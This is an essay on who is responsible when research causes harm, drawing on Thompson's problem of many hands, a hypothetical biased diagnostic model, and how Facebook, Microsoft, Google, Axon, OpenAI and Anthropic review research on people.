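A rule that made authors disclose earlier ethics flags would show who had received a warning, but not who was at fault if the research later hurt someone. By then an ethics committee, a funder's panel and several reviewers may have approved the project, perhaps with help from an LLM, and each can say that others were also supposed to check it. Waeiss and colleagues already worry that researchers leave their responsibility to IRBs, and adding reviewers could give researchers more people to leave it to.

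### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) adds that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that the search for others who were responsible often stops there. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

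Thompson would judge people one at a time. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, goes through the excuses that people in organisations tend to offer:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one person, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible.
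- "I didn't know." This fails if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.
- "I had no choice." Officials usually mean that they disliked all their options, but they still chose among them.

Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the total for which individuals can fairly be held responsible. He proposes giving named people the job of monitoring how an organisation works and correcting its weak points. If they neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. He admits that this involves even more people, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) say they think Thompson and others concluded too quickly that individual responsibility is inadequate when people act together.

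### A biased diagnostic model

In a hypothetical case, a university team trains a model to tell harmless moles from cancerous ones, using photographs of the skin of 3,000 consenting hospital patients. The money comes from a federal funder with a review panel modeled on Stanford's. The IRB approves the study. The funder's panel notices that most of the hospital's patients have light skin, and the team promises to test the model on darker skin before releasing it. The team runs out of time, releases the model without the test, and mentions the gap in one sentence of its paper, which a conference accepts. A company builds the model into an app for clinics, and the app misses cancers in patients with dark skin.

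| Who passed the project | What they had to judge | What they could refuse | What they face if they got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Risks to the photographed patients, their consent and whether the team selected them fairly | Permission to photograph anyone | Federal action against the university if the board broke the rules |
| Funder's panel | Possible harm to society, and the team's plan for reducing it | A favourable recommendation; the funder could then refuse the money | No formal sanction |
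| Conference reviewers | The quality of the paper, and whether it dealt honestly with limitations and harm | Publication | No formal sanction |

The IRB answers mainly for procedure. A university's written promise to the government, HHS's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, binds its boards as well as the university. The University of Maryland Eastern Shore's *Federalwide Assurance of Compliance with DHHS Regulations* also bars the university from spending federal money on human subjects research until it has met the requirements, so a board that skipped its review could put a grant at risk. If the board followed the rules, it has done its job even if the app later harms thousands of people, because those people were never subjects in the study. The board might have asked about skin colour when it considered whether patients were selected fairly, but it did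 not have to ask how well the finished model would work.

The conference's reviewers depended on what the authors told them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI agents on planning experiments, marked the NeurIPS question about IRB approval as not applicable, explaining that two unpaid labmates had assessed some of the models' output and that formal review seemed unnecessary. The decision was probably sensible, but the authors made it themselves. In the skin cancer case, reviewers would have seen one honest sentence about limitations and had no reason to suspect a broken promise.

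Thompson advises describing the failure narrowly. Harm to patients with dark skin has too many causes for anyone to answer for all of it, but the lead researcher can answer for the team's release of the model without the test it had promised. The lead researcher cannot plead ignorance, because the panel had given a warning. The funder's officer, who read the annual report and did not ask about the test, has a smaller failure to answer for. The company is responsible for selling a diagnostic product without checking it on the patients who would use it, even if a rival would have sold the same app.

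This exercise also shows a fault in the arrangement itself, which is that the panel's record of the promise never reached the conference. The funder, the university and the conference could divide the duty among named people:

- The lead researcher runs the test and reports the result.
- One officer at the funder holds back the last payment until the result arrives.
- The area chair at the conference compares the paper with the team's written commitments, which the authors must attach.
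- Someone at the university checks each year whether the other three have done this, and proposes changes if they have not.

An LLM cannot fill any of these roles, because nobody can discipline it. Reviewers who use one should answer for its output. Some participants in the workshop described by Kerasidou and colleagues thought the same should apply to researchers. If a committee member signs a review that relies on an LLM's summary, and the summary leaves out the patients' skin colour, that member answers for the omission.

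Assigning responsibility by role works less well for harm that nobody expected. Researchers have long known that medical AI can fail groups missing from its data, so a team that overlooks this is negligent. But if a model did damage of an entirely new kind, everyone on the list could have done their duty. Thompson would still allow courts or regulators to make the organisations pay, which would compensate the victims without wrongly blaming one person.

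### Independence, stopping power and sanctions

Thompson wants overseers to be independent, so that nobody can put undue pressure on them, and well informed, so that they cannot plead ignorance. Anyone whose advice is meant to prevent harm also needs some way to get it acted on. The main proposals for AI research differ in how independent the reviewers are of the researcher, whether they can stop a project, and what happens to a researcher who ignores them.

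| Proposal | Independence from the researcher | Power to stop a project | Consequence of ignoring the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American IRB | Moderate: mostly colleagues at the same institution, with at least one outsider | Yes, within its remit | The research breaks federal or university rules, and the university may lose money |
| Funder's panel | Moderate at Stanford: faculty from other departments | No, but the funder can refuse the money | Depends on the funder |
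| Conference review | High: usually strangers | No, but the organisers can refuse publication | Rejection, or later withdrawal of the paper |
| Researchers' own reflection | None, or little if an ethicist joins the team | Only the team can stop | Usually none |
| AI tool for researchers | Low: the team chooses the tool and what to tell it | No | None |
| Liability instead of prior review | High: a court decides | No, because it acts after the harm | Damages, if the injured person can prove the case |

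IRBs do well on all three tests, but only for risks to subjects. Conference reviewers are more independent than IRB members but can do less, because the team has already finished the work. Researchers have the most power to stop the work but are the least independent.

Ethics committees are too inconsistent to be given the power to veto research because of possible later harm, even though the Zurich committee's advice had no effect. Contractual commitments like the European Research Council's can bind a team without a veto.

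### Company research and the Common Rule

Most company research is not subject to these checks, except under rules like China's, because a firm that funds its own studies usually needs neither IRB approval nor a grant and can keep the results private. Two years after the dispute over Facebook's emotion experiment, Schroeder (2016) argued that letting private companies set their own rules for research on customers was no longer feasible.

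*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) presents an internal company study of sales conversations with customers, some of them elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure. The researchers replaced names and removed phone numbers, but no IRB reviewed the work, so the people who wanted to run the study also decided that it could go ahead. They wrote that a board might have found it exempt. They were unusually frank in acknowledging that accepting a platform's terms of service is not informed consent to published research, and that vulnerable customers like these deserved closer ethical scrutiny. They recommended formal review for any future study that intervenes in conversations.

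Microsoft created an early alternative. Its Research Ethics Review Program, which dates from 2013, advises, trains and reviews company teams that do academic research with people or their data, according to Microsoft Research. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how the company built a framework and a submission system for researchers who study the web. The programme supports an IRB registered with OHRP since 2017 and gives teams a list of questions about the effects of using a particular data set. Bernstein and colleagues used the programme as a model for Stanford's ESR because Microsoft's reviewers consider how research affects communities and societies as well as individuals. But the programme covers academic research, so it may never review a product test that nobody plans to publish.

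Facebook first described its research review system in October 2014, after criticism of the emotion experiment. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) explains how it worked two years later. An employee proposed each study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as a change to the colour of a button. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal topics went to an extended group of five people with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. The group could consult outsiders, and research began only when all its members agreed that the benefits were clear and that the team had dealt with the possible harms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, all five were Facebook employees.

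An experiment on users' moods would probably go to the five-member group under this system, which is an improvement on 2012, and one member's doubts would be enough to stop it. But the benefits the group weighs include benefits to Facebook. Jackman also does not mention asking users for consent or telling them afterwards, and the main complaints about the emotion experiment were that Facebook had done neither. Much also depends on the research lead, who decides which studies the group sees.

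### Google's council and Axon's board

Some companies have invited outsiders to advise them. Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote for Google that the council's eight members would meet four times that year, discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition, and publish a summary.

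People inside and outside Google objected to the council's membership, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced four days after the launch that he would not take part, and Google staff began a petition the next day, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Time reports that hundreds of employees signed it to demand James's removal. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it could not "function as we wanted" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

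The council did not last long enough to give unwelcome advice, so nobody knows how Google would have responded. But its dissolution shows that a company can easily disband a body that exists only at its invitation, and that employees can have more influence than advisers, at least when hundreds of them act together.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for four years. Its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, but it changed some of Axon's decisions. Former members say in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

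The board spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against even a narrow trial, in which police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. Shortly afterwards a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones that would work with AI-powered surveillance in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Former board members say that they pleaded with Axon to hold back and that the company broke its commitment to consult them.

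Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June, after the company announced plans for a Taser drone. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He said it was unfortunate that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The company paused the project.

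The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports what happened next. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council to review a limited number of products each year. Axon called it independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it. The old board's reports disappeared from the company's website. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale.

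Resigning was the board's only sanction, and it worked for a time. But members can resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see what the company is planning. Axon also faced public criticism, including a shareholder proposal to end the drone work. Quiet resignations would probably have achieved less.

### What AI companies say about studies of their users

AI companies now study how their products affect people, and the safeguards they describe vary with the kind of study. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In one, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days under different settings while researchers measured loneliness, emotional dependence and other outcomes. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), both organisations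 had approval from WCG IRB, a commercial review board, and participants gave explicit consent and received $100 for completing the study.

In the other study, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations of ordinary users, looking for signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence. It also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Phang and colleagues call the experiment IRB-approved. They call the analysis of conversations privacy-preserving because no person read them and the researchers kept only the classifiers' labels. However, they linked the labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. An IRB considers more than privacy, and might also have asked whether OpenAI should offer help to users who showed signs of dependence.

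Commercial boards have their own problem of independence. Coons reports that Rosenfeld, a former head of Western IRB, a forerunner of WCG, said there were real doubts when he joined the industry in 2008 about whether companies could do ethics review for profit, since sponsors and scientists paid for it and participants did not. WCG is still more independent than five employees would be, because OpenAI cannot discipline its reviewers, but OpenAI can take its next study to another board.

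Anthropic relies on legal and privacy review for its research on how people use Claude. Its *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw only summaries, after "the same legal and privacy review as our internal work". Anthropic could object to their findings only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, and the groups were free to publish results that embarrassed the company.

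Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the company's legal and privacy teams reviewed each final study plan, and how its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data, and they could not. The company does not count conclusions about large groups of anonymous users as a breach of privacy, and says that those who design and approve a study should deal with concerns about groups. Its arrangements therefore protect individuals better than groups.

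Anthropic also has Claude interview users for research. Anthropic's privacy policy bases these interviews on consent, where the company asks for it, and on "legitimate interests", a ground in data protection law that does not require consent. Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and that staff who need the answers can see them. This notice helps people decide whether to take part, but it comes from the company that wants the interview. An ethics committee could ask whether the company needs to combine the two sources.

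### Close to the work, dependent on the employer

Internal boards have advantages that outsiders struggle to match. Axon's advisers learned what the company was considering long before the public did, so they could object before anything was built. Microsoft's reviewers see many studies of web users and can suggest methods that have worked before. Facebook runs many harmless tests, and its research leads could approve one without waiting for a monthly meeting. If internal review were as slow as the slowest university boards, teams would have a strong reason to avoid it by labeling their research as product development.

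But the employer appoints the members, decides what they see and can replace them. An employee who repeatedly blocks profitable studies may reasonably worry about promotion. Thompson expected this conflict because overseers learn most about an organisation from friends and experience inside it, and those ties make them less independent. Outsiders on a company's board have weaker ties but still depend on the company for information.

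Two boards can share the task of ethical review. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education (2026)* reports an experiment in which university students learned Python or game theory with or without an LLM. Both Microsoft's review programme and Princeton University's IRB approved it. Microsoft's reviewers know the company's research, and Princeton's do not work for Microsoft. This works only when a company has a university partner that reviews the whole study. In the Facebook experiment, Cornell reviewed only its own researchers' part.

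A company acting alone could make its board harder to ignore. It could appoint outside members for fixed terms, let them publish their advice, and require any executive who overrides them to sign a written explanation. At Axon, Smith would have had to give his reasons for rejecting an eight-to-four vote before he announced the drones, and shareholders could have held him to them. The company would still be free to abolish these rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine to resign, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". For company research on people, such a law could start by requiring approval from a registered board before the work begins, which Microsoft and OpenAI have already obtained voluntarily for some of their studies.
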